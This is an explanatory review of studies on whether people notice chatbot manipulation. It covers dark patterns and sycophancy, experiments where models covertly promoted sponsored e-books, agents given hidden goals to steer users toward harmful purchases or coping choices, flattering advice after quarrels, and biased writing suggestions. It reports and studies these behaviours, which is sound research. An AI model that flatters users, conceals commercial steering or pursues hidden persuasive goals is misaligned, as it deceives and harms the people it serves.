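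The experiment in *AI Watchdog* did not include this comparison. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of dark patterns, and they could flag any turn that seemed manipulative. Eighty per cent flagged no such turn. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns, and went along with the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases. By contrast, half of the participants in Shi and colleagues' study had recognised flattery.

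The two figures are not strictly comparable. Flagging a turn interrupts the task, so some people may have noticed the flattery and carried on without flagging it. Human coders also found that some chats lacked the dark pattern the script called for. But a tool warned most participants about dark patterns before or during the chat, which should have made flagging more common if it had any effect. The gap is large enough that side-by-side recognition should not be used to estimate everyday detection.

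The same caution applies to brand favouritism, despite its high result of 31 out of 34. *AI Watchdog* cites a realistic shopping task in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was promoting sponsored products.

The interviewees were also unusual. All were between 18 and 29, many studied computing or design, and everyone had used an LLM at least five times in the previous month. Shi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that young adults are among the heaviest users and may meet new risks early. It is hard to say whether older people would have recognised manipulation more or less often, since they may have less experience of how chatbots behave but may also be less used to excusing it.

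### Complaints that predate current chatbots

People objected to several of these tactics before ChatGPT was released. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2024), Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek surveyed 80 smartphone users in August 2022 about app notifications, self-checkout machines and other systems that talk to people. Eleven of the respondents then kept diaries for about a week, recording 125 notifications in total that bothered them, and discussed these in interviews and workshops.

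Among the survey respondents, 26% complained of pushiness and 21% complained of systems that played on their emotions. One person resented having to feel sad when an app acted hurt, because "I WANT to be able to ignore my phone". Others disliked what they called mothering. A bedtime reminder made one respondent feel bad about not being ready to sleep, and another compared such messages to a parent who does not let you answer back. Some of these messages were well-meant advice, which suggests that users do not accept a bossy tone just because the advice benefits them.

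Fake care was an even more common complaint, from 39% of the respondents. People found it condescending when a machine pretended to be concerned about them, and one man disliked an investing app that told him "well done". A diary keeper said she could dismiss a friendly greeting because everyone who opened the app would get the same one. An LLM's praise can be harder to recognise as generic because it can refer to something the user has just written. In the IQ scenario, the LLM complimented the user's curiosity and clear expression. This may be one reason so many interviewees accepted flattery, although the researchers in 2022 had specifically asked for things people disliked, so they would not have heard much about praise that worked.

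An earlier survey, *End User Accounts of Dark Patterns as Felt Manipulation* (Gray, Chen and colleagues, 2021), asked about manipulation more broadly. It collected 169 complete responses in English and Mandarin, mostly from China and the United States. Respondents were 42 on average, and the researchers recruited partly through online groups about shopping and parenting to avoid too many designers and students. When asked whether apps and websites were designed to manipulate them, 134 said yes.

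Their reasons differed from those researchers usually give. General distrust of a product came up most often, with 103 mentions, followed by the collection of personal information (72) and tracking (51). People named a specific trick only 28 times. Some also counted viruses and hacking as manipulation. People became suspicious of intrusive advertisements, misspellings or an unprofessional appearance. A chatbot's fluent reply has none of these flaws, so someone who relies on sloppy design as a warning sign will find little to distrust in it.

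Respondents sometimes realised what had happened only when they faced the consequences. One American woman, whom Gray and colleagues call Amy, bought a face cream through a Facebook post and later discovered that she had signed up for a subscription. She had already lost money, and cancelling took time. A user who accepts a chatbot's slanted answer about an election may never face a consequence that reveals the slant.

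The older studies show that people disliked guilt trips, nagging, insincere praise and intrusive data collection before LLMs. They do not show how well people detect manipulation, because respondents in both were asked to recall examples.

### Recognising manipulation and preferring it anyway

Shi and colleagues found that when participants recognised the dark pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases (18%). The share was highest for the paywalled article (10 of 19) and lowest for brand favouritism (1 of 31). It was 8 of 25 for the flattering reply, 8 of 29 for profiling and 7 of 27 for the slanted election answer.

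These totals do not match the recognition results. The 34 participants each saw 11 scenarios, which makes 374 cases, and an average of 7.5 recognised patterns per person gives about 255 recognised cases, not 310. The counts per pattern don't reach 310 either. The six in the table add up to 142, so nearly every participant would have had to recognise each of the other five, but the preference results list only 27 people for ideological steering and 29 for profiling. The two sets of results also differ on how many people recognised flattery (17 in the first, 25 in the second) and opaque sources (15 and 19).

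The most likely explanation is that the larger numbers include people who needed help to recognise the pattern, though this is an inference. When a participant saw nothing wrong with either reply, the interviewer defined the pattern, and some then recognised it. One participant said she would not have realised the praise was manipulation if nobody had pointed it out.

If this is right, the 18% figure is weaker evidence than it seems about people who spot manipulation unaided. The count for flattery grew by eight, and eight people preferred the flattering reply, so possibly none of them had spotted it unaided. For the paywalled article, the count grew by only four while ten people preferred the reply, so at least six must have recognised the pattern unaided and liked the reply anyway. But in that scenario the user has the most to gain, and the cost falls mainly on the publisher.

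Some people wanted what the manipulative reply offered. A student preferred the IQ estimate, even though she did not entirely believe it, because she wanted an exact number rather than a cautious refusal. She had not noticed the flattery until someone pointed it out, and she thought it would have subtly influenced her. The engineer who had been uncomfortable with the personal question also said it could be a fun twist if he were talking to a chatbot for entertainment.

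Others considered the steering harmless or unavoidable. A biology student had been suspicious of the Amazon links because of past experience, but they did not bother her, since Amazon is popular and the suggestions were convenient. A computer science student thought everybody expects promotions to be part of the business model. He also preferred the summary of the paywalled article, though he conceded that such summaries might be bad for the economy and society.

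Shi and colleagues describe a larger group that resisted steering and a smaller one that accepted it. The quotations suggest that people's reactions depended more on the particular reply than on what type of person they were. The computer science student, for example, didn't mind promotions but harshly criticised flattery, because he wanted a chatbot to tell him when he had asked a bad question.

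In the other 82% of cases, participants rejected the manipulative reply. Many felt that the chatbot was pursuing a goal that conflicted with their own, and some felt betrayed once they understood what it was doing. Several planned to protect themselves by checking one-sided claims elsewhere, asking for facts without promotion or praise, or telling the chatbot that they did not want to buy anything. They described these plans in interviews about imaginary requests, and nobody observed whether they carried them out or whether a chatbot would comply.

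Some participants rejected the manipulation but felt helpless against it. One said that users cannot avoid ideological steering they don't notice. The engineer thought he could do nothing about a politically slanted model except stop using it. *AI Watchdog* gives some support to their pessimism. Its participants flagged pretended human feelings and experiences more often than any other pattern, in 14% of cases, but still followed the chatbot's recommendations 73% of the time.

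### Whom people blamed

Participants blamed different parties in different scenarios. For the fake counsellor, 22 of the 34 blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. For the dubious references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. A false licence number looks like something a person decided to allow, whereas invented references look like a malfunction. Participants could not know the real cause in either case.

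Blaming the model may be new. When Gray and colleagues asked whom to blame for manipulative apps and websites, respondents could pick several answers. Of the 169 respondents, 97 chose designers, 92 chose other stakeholders such as the company, 54 chose developers, and only 8 chose technical issues. However, the survey described technical issues as things like screen or device quality and did not offer the app itself as an answer, so the list of answers may explain part of the difference.

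Experiments on other kinds of harm suggest that people blame an AI more when it appears to choose its own methods. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In another version, where the user ordered the hacking, the AI's rating was 47 and the user's was 87. Adding the developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause, but did not change their view of the AI in the same way. The user sets the harm in motion in this story but is the target in a manipulative chat, so the exact ratings probably do not carry over.

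Even so, people sometimes blame the target. Six of Shi and colleagues' participants blamed the user in the flattery scenario because they thought users should not trust a chatbot blindly. In the 2021 survey, 34 respondents blamed themselves, and Amy thought she should have been smart enough to see the trap. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) found this tendency in every scenario it tested. Participants criticised the person in the story for continuing to argue with the AI or not switching to another one, and the more experienced users often faulted the person's instructions.

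Users have especially little reason to blame themselves for a chatbot's flattery. The user in the scenario had asked for honesty and no praise, which is about as careful as an ordinary person can be. People who blame themselves for the flattery also have less reason to complain to the company, so complaints may understate how often users feel manipulated.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied people who role-play with characters on Character.AI, where users can create and share their own. When a conversation turned unpleasant, some participants blamed the platform, and others blamed themselves or the character's creator.

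Another participant in the scenario interviews felt that something was wrong but said, "I don't know who to blame", and one suspected a technical fault. A third blamed both the model and the company, but thought that a disclaimer made the company's responsibility less clear. Shi and colleagues do not accept a disclaimer as an excuse, and argue that the organisations behind a chatbot should be held responsible for its behaviour, whatever users believe caused it. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not have revealed to users in these scenarios that it was flattering them or favouring a shop.

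## Do people notice when a chatbot steers what they buy?

When Shi and colleagues showed people a chatbot's product links beside a neutral answer, 31 of 34 recognised the favouritism. But shoppers normally see only one answer, and they are thinking about what to buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 people in that situation. Each person chose an e-book to receive after the study, and the researchers secretly treated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. This let them compare how often a chatbot steered people towards those books with how often people noticed.

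### A bookshop with secret sponsors

The participants lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week. They could choose from 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

Software chose the sponsored books at random. In the chat versions of the shop, the model searched the catalogue for the five books closest to what the shopper wanted, and one of the five became sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited shoppers no better on average than the others, and shoppers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A rate clearly above 20% is an effect of the promotion.

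The researchers ran the first three versions in the table in January 2026 with 1,209 people, and the other two in February with another 803. Each person used only one version. Those who chatted were again randomly assigned one of five leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Version | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
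|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them at the top of each results page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | Showed them first, and instructed the model to persuade readers to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, but warned readers beforehand and marked the books "Sponsored" | 55.5% | 35.1% |
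| Concealed persuasion | Instructed the model to persuade readers without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

### What changed people's choices

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% is small enough to be chance. Choices shifted sharply only when the model had instructions to sell. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that ads in a dialogue could influence people far more than ordinary search ads, because an AI can respond to each person's questions and concerns. The e-book results support this only for a chatbot that uses the conversation to promote something. The five models did not differ clearly, so the effect does not seem specific to one company's product.

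The warning and label did less than the researchers had predicted. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than under active persuasion, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of about ten points, so labels may still have a smaller benefit that they missed. The two groups also took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less certain. More than half of the people who received a warning still chose a sponsored book.

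The researchers looked for eleven persuasion tactics in the chats. Three LLMs labelled each book description, and a tactic counted only when all three agreed. Under active persuasion, the models almost always described sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language, and they often tied these books to the reader's stated tastes. They frequently made impressive claims about a book's reputation that had no support in the catalogue, but seldom claims that contradicted it. They also talked down the other books, either with caveats or with descriptions too flat to give any reason to read them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

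The chatbots seem to have swayed readers more by talking down the other books than by praising the sponsored ones. Caveats about the other books had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of those books and then by appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise for sponsored books was so common that the researchers could hardly tell whether it worked. The associations don't prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the models picked their tactics as each chat developed, and readers who were easy to persuade may have prompted more of them. If they did cause the choices, this helps to explain why so few people noticed. Readers can see that a chatbot is gushing about one book, but they have no fair descriptions of the other four to compare with the flat ones.

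In the labelled version, the models used much the same tactics, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. In the concealed version, they treated sponsored and unsponsored books more alike. This made them about 20 points less persuasive than under active persuasion, although their 40.7% success rate was still twice the chance rate. A seller might not find concealment worthwhile, because most people noticed nothing under active persuasion either.

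### Why the detection score is so low

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's score is the percentage of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The detection score is the average across all participants.

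Under active persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives a score of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179). This score combines how many people reported bias with how accurately they named the sponsored books, so it is not the share of people who spotted the promotion.

The low score comes mainly from people who noticed nothing. If the 22.3% who reported bias had named only sponsored books, the score would have risen to just 22.3%. If everyone had reported bias and named books as accurately as this group did, it would have been about 80%. The pattern is the same in the concealed version, where only 14.6% of people reported bias but 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored.

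Some of the people who reported bias might have done so anyway. Judging by the scores for search and chat placement, around one person in ten reported bias in those versions too, and their guesses about which products the system had favoured were close to chance. Active persuasion therefore added perhaps ten percentage points to the share of people who suspected something, and concealed persuasion added only a few. The accuracy of people's suspicions changed more than the share who had them.

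The question may also have missed people who saw the promotion but didn't think of it as bias. In the labelled version, everyone had received a warning and the labels stayed on screen, yet the score was only 35.1%. It seems unlikely that nearly all the others overlooked both. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot was arguing. Similarly, some readers in the unlabelled versions may have noticed that the chatbot strongly promoted one book but taken this for an honest recommendation, because they didn't know the reason for it and so had no cause to be careful.

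These figures also don't show whether the people who noticed were the ones who resisted. When the chatbot actively persuaded people, the share who chose a sponsored book was about 41 percentage points above chance, so the chatbot changed many choices, but it is impossible to tell which readers would otherwise have picked a different book.

### A book or a dollar

The researchers also wanted to know whether people valued the books the chatbot had steered them towards. After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take a $1 bonus instead. In a pilot, the bonus was $2, and almost everyone took the money.

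Between 30.3% and 38.7% of people kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people. They argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily given up their books for cash, and at a higher rate than the search group.

In the comparison, people who had faced a persuasive chatbot valued their choice about as much as others did. But "conviction" is a strong word when about two thirds of every group preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Participants who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

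The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and which books had been sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions and by 3.2 points with chat placement. The 1.2-point drop in the search version could be chance. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

Only about a third of participants had kept a book in the first place, so a five-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The fraction may be higher among people who had chosen a sponsored book. If only they changed their minds, and they had originally kept their books at the average rate, then under active persuasion nearly a quarter of those who kept a sponsored book would have given it up after learning about the sponsorship.

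Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as reactance against the manipulation. A simpler explanation is that learning about the promotion removed a reason to think the book was good. A reader could calmly conclude that the chatbot's praise was worthless and take the dollar. Both explanations fit the data, and both may be true of some people.

People in the labelled version changed their minds at the same rate as the others, although they had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. The researchers think participants learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, because the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. A "Sponsored" label shows that a book is promoted, but not that the chatbot has also been discouraging the reader from choosing the alternatives. Keeping the book after learning this is some evidence that a person stands by the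 choice, but it may not make the choice autonomous.

### How far the results reach

Most people risk very little when they choose a free e-book, as participants did in the study by Salvi and colleagues. They might compare expensive products, such as laptops or pension plans, more carefully, but the study did not test these. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books on the web, so suspicious participants couldn't check reviews as they could outside an experiment.

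Other features of the study may have made the persuasion weaker than it could be in a real shop. The software chose sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would try to reach people already likely to want its product. Each participant also shopped only once. Over many sessions, users might come to trust a chatbot more, or learn to recognise its sales talk.

The models promoted the books because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiments show what a shop could do with these models, but they don't measure how often shops do this. The researchers later could not send the e-books because of logistical problems, and paid participants the price of the book instead. This did not affect the results, because participants didn't know about the change when they made their choices.

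### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, the day the second e-book experiment started. The ads can appear for adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can switch the ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company was still updating in October, says that labelled ads appear below ChatGPT's response. OpenAI repeats its promise that ads do not influence answers, and adds that they run on systems separate from the chat model. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ad on the user's screen, though the user can share it with the chatbot and ask about it. Users who turn off personalisation still get ads, but OpenAI stops using their other chats to select them.

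OpenAI's promise about answers has stayed the same since February, but the way it selects ads, or at least its description of it, has changed. At launch, OpenAI said that when several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant ad first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids alongside relevance. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that most campaigns used bids based on clicks or optimised for outcomes. Advertisers' bids can therefore affect which ad a user sees, even if they do not affect the answer above it.

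In September, OpenAI also started testing a new ad format called Sponsored Agents. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, users who click an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that the test involves selected advertisers in the United States. Users can explain what they want, ask follow-up questions and then follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI labels this conversation and keeps it separate from the one in which the ad appeared.

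None of the five e-book versions matches an ordinary ChatGPT ad. Under active persuasion, the chatbot promoted the book within its answer to the reader's question. A ChatGPT ad is labelled and appears below the answer, where users can skip it, and the model isn't instructed to argue for it. The 61.2% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how strongly OpenAI's current ads influence people.

Early results from some advertisers suggest that people mostly do skip the ads. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* cites advertisers whose ChatGPT ads had a click rate of about 0.91%, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search. Nobody controlled for differences between the ads. Click rates also measure something different from the e-book experiments, in which every participant had to choose a book.

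Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled version of the experiment, since a business sponsors a chatbot that talks to the customer about what to buy. But in the experiment, one assistant recommended both sponsored and unsponsored books, so readers had some reason to treat it as a neutral adviser. Someone who clicks on an ad and opens a separate conversation knows she is talking to a seller's agent, and may discount what it says. The results of the labelled version give some reason to doubt that a label alone would make her do so.

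Users cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise about answers. The e-book results suggest that most people would not notice if a company put paid preferences into its chatbot's answers. People can also suspect ads where there are none. An essay on Schneier on Security, written before the ad test began, described "rampant speculation" among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. So neither complaints nor a lack of them would show whether the answers contain advertising. Checking would require access to the system's instructions and records, which is why Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits.

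### Distrust and continued use

In the poll behind Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, 63% of US adults agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 people online on 27 and 28 January 2026, and the poll had a margin of error of 3.6 points, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. Search Engine Journal reports that 27% agreed strongly and 36% somewhat, while 24% disagreed. People sometimes agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, but that probably wasn't the main reason here, because 52% disagreed that ads would simplify buying things.

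These people were asked about a plan, almost two weeks before the first ads appeared. The questions referred to ads in ChatGPT, and Ipsos describes the plan as "putting paid placement in the ChatGPT responses", but OpenAI put the ads below the responses. Anyone who imagined ads inside the answers was judging something closer to the e-book experiments than to what OpenAI launched.

Survey respondents sound more tolerant of ads when reminded that ads keep the service free. In May 2026 the research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants. Among those with free versions, 60% said they would keep using them with ads, 17% would pay to avoid ads, and 17% would switch to an assistant without them. In Britain, YouGov found that 66% of people who use generative AI were open to ads if the tools stayed free, while 21% would rather pay.

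The pollster Will Johnson found more hostility among US adults in general. In *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning* (2026), he reports that 41% called AI ads intrusive and 26% called them helpful, but only 8% would pay a monthly fee for an AI without ads. He does not give the sample size. He notes that people who choose a free version with ads may simply be unwilling to pay, rather than happy with the ads.

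Many people use chatbots despite their doubts. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though the earlier survey worded the question differently. By October, ChatGPT had ads in 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That total includes people who pay for a plan without ads, so it doesn't show how users react to advertising.

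OpenAI said in March that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them, but gave no figures for either. A low dismissal rate is hard to interpret, because people may leave an ad on the screen if they like it, don't care, or haven't looked at it.

The people in Ipsos' survey said they would trust the results less, not that they would stop using them, so continued use does not show that they were insincere. People can doubt an answer and still find it useful, especially when it is free and they can check it elsewhere. It is less certain that doubt protects them, since the readers who had been warned about sponsored books chose them almost as often as those who had not.

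The most common worry among Zappi's respondents was the number of ads (42%). A third worried that answers would become biased towards advertisers, and 28% that ads would become hard to distinguish from answers. Users can see when there are too many ads, but they would find it much harder to notice that a chatbot had described a sponsor's rivals briefly and without enthusiasm.

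## Do people notice when a chatbot shapes what they think or write?

In the e-book experiment, researchers could check people's suspicions against a list of sponsored books. No such list exists when a chatbot advises someone on a quarrel or drafts a paragraph about immigration. To study these cases, researchers usually give a chatbot a hidden goal or a fixed attitude, compare people who used different versions, and look at what they thought of it. Most users thought well of chatbots that had steered them, but several studies never measured whether users had noticed the steering.

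### Advice on purchases and personal problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions to make with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. Others decided how to deal with an emotional problem, such as criticism at work or a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one option the researchers considered best and three they designed to be harmful. The harmful products were a suspiciously cheap one with hardly any reviews, one that was over budget, and one with a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself.

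Participants rated the options, chatted with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent was told to serve the user. The manipulative agent was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the best one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

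| Decision | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| | Manipulative | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| | Manipulative | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

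The first column of percentages shows shares of decisions, and the other two show shares of people. The study's abstract gives a higher figure (35.8%) for the neutral agent in financial decisions, but even against that baseline, the manipulative agents raised harmful choices by more than 20 percentage points.

The helpfulness ratings don't fully support Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, since someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect it of having an agenda. The researchers also didn't ask about hidden motives. The participants in the last column raised the subject themselves, and others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

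The list of tactics didn't make the agent more effective at moving people to harmful options, but it may have made its influence easier to notice. In financial decisions, the share of people who mentioned a hidden motive more than doubled, although with groups of about 40 people, that is only a handful of extra participants. The agent seldom used guilt trips. Most often it tried to make the person feel good, which it did in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. Users would probably not complain that such replies were unhelpful.

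The stakes were imaginary, and the products had no brand names, so participants couldn't rely on a shop or maker they knew. For the emotional problems, what the researchers counted as harmful is also debatable, because some people may just need to vent after a bad day at work. The comparison with the neutral agent is still informative, because all the groups rated the options about the same before they started chatting.

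### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

In the nine Google DeepMind studies, using manipulative tactics more often also did not reliably lead to more influence. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) from how far people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). They argue that high propensity is wrong in itself because it is an attempt to get around people's judgment, even if it fails.

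Another language model checked the conversations about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and maligning other groups. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal and instructions not to deceive.

Despite this gap, the two versions changed people's policy views about equally. Both were more effective than the one-sided information cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them, and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Neither had a clear effect on whether people donated part of their bonus.

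The results were different in the other two domains. In finance, where the model was most effective, both versions made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their investment strategy, and the tactics helped only to strengthen beliefs people already held. In health, where participants chose between two invented supplements, only the version with tactics reversed more beliefs than the cards did. The version without tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. So tactics sometimes matter, but the number of cues did not predict where.

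The kind of cue may matter more than the number. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations are weak, and the model may have resorted to guilt when someone was already resisting. But they fit with people's complaints about guilt trips in apps before LLMs. Tactics that annoy people are easier to notice and probably easier to resist.

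Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how knowledgeable, objective, helpful and repetitive the model was. The reported answers show participants' general impressions, not whether they noticed the manipulation. Participants liked the model least on health, which is also where it influenced them least. But the weak effect may have other causes. The model's safety training may have made it stick closely to its instructions on health, and the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive.

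People's actions also sometimes diverged from their stated beliefs. In the health and policy studies, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to commit to an action or spend money, even though their beliefs strengthened less. Asking only about opinions would have underestimated how much the conversations affected them.

### Flattery after a quarrel

A chatbot can influence a decision just by agreeing with the user, even if it has no hidden goal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took the poster's side in 51% of cases, although the forum had judged all of these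 posters to be in the wrong.

The researchers then tested the effects of such approval in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. All ratings were on a seven-point scale.

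| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after approval | Willingness to make amends, after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences are relative to people who got a disapproving reply. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had taken their side.

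The experiments had no neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The effect was also smallest there, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

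Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had merely echoed their views. These remarks don't show how common the mistake was or how objective people found the model on average. In the second experiment, people who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval. People will naturally feel surer of their own opinion when they hear it repeated by a source they think is neutral.

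In the same experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was identical. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse, but its approval affected them just as much.

These results don't show that people would be better off without a chatbot's advice, and a study of a larger set of decisions suggests the opposite. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, moral and non-moral, simple and complex. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more reasons for what people were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their first inclination, which most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had not expected. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect.

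The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with critical advice, whereas Schwardmann's main finding is about how AI advice affects a person's initial leaning. Even a flattering adviser can mention something the user hadn't thought of, so sycophancy can make advice less useful without making it worse than no advice. Their findings do conflict on what people want, since Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. People may well welcome approval more after describing a painful quarrel than when solving an economic problem.

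### Suggestions that set the topic

When a chatbot influences what someone writes, part of that influence is visible in the text. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write a short post on whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured social media for some participants and criticised it for others. According to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), the experiment showed that such an assistant can shift what people write and the attitudes they report afterwards, often without their awareness.

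To find out how this happens, Bhat, Jakesch and colleagues had 19 people do the same task and interviewed them straight afterwards. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking. Participants learned of the assistant's bias only after the interview.

The suggestions appeared when a writer stopped typing for about two seconds, which is often when they are working out what to say next. People interrupted this thinking to read the suggestion, then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which takes less effort than coming up with an argument. If they accepted it, they typically shortened it, changed a few words or added an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, because people respond to ideas instead of starting from their own.

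Most writers never felt that someone else was in charge. They could reject any suggestion and change the text later. One noticed drifting from a neutral position and was comfortable with that, saying, "I have my free will, I hope." Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because "they weren't wrong". Two writers came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

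Some people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. One remarked on how positive the suggestions were, thought the assistant had an agenda, and found it annoying. Another felt a suggestion was more negative than they wanted to be. But noticing did not fully protect people from the assistant's influence. Two participants who disagreed with a suggestion wanted to argue against it, so they wrote about a subject the assistant had chosen.

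Logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment show a similar pattern on a larger scale. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. They wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness if the assistant was critical, and more about contact with people around the world if it was favourable. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it as if they had seen none. Even when only the sentences people typed themselves were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

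Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. The suggestions continued what the person had just written, so someone who began writing about bullying would have received more suggestions about bullying. The difference between the favourable and critical groups does not have this problem, because people were assigned an assistant at random.

### Approving an altered opinion

People who write with a chatbot often ask for a whole paragraph and then check it, which should make changes easier to catch than in a stream of half-sentences. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a number, in bullet points and in a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these. Participants had to edit it until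 it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and their own paragraph.

Participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of those edits were light. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. They weren't just saving effort, since they had already written their own paragraphs. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

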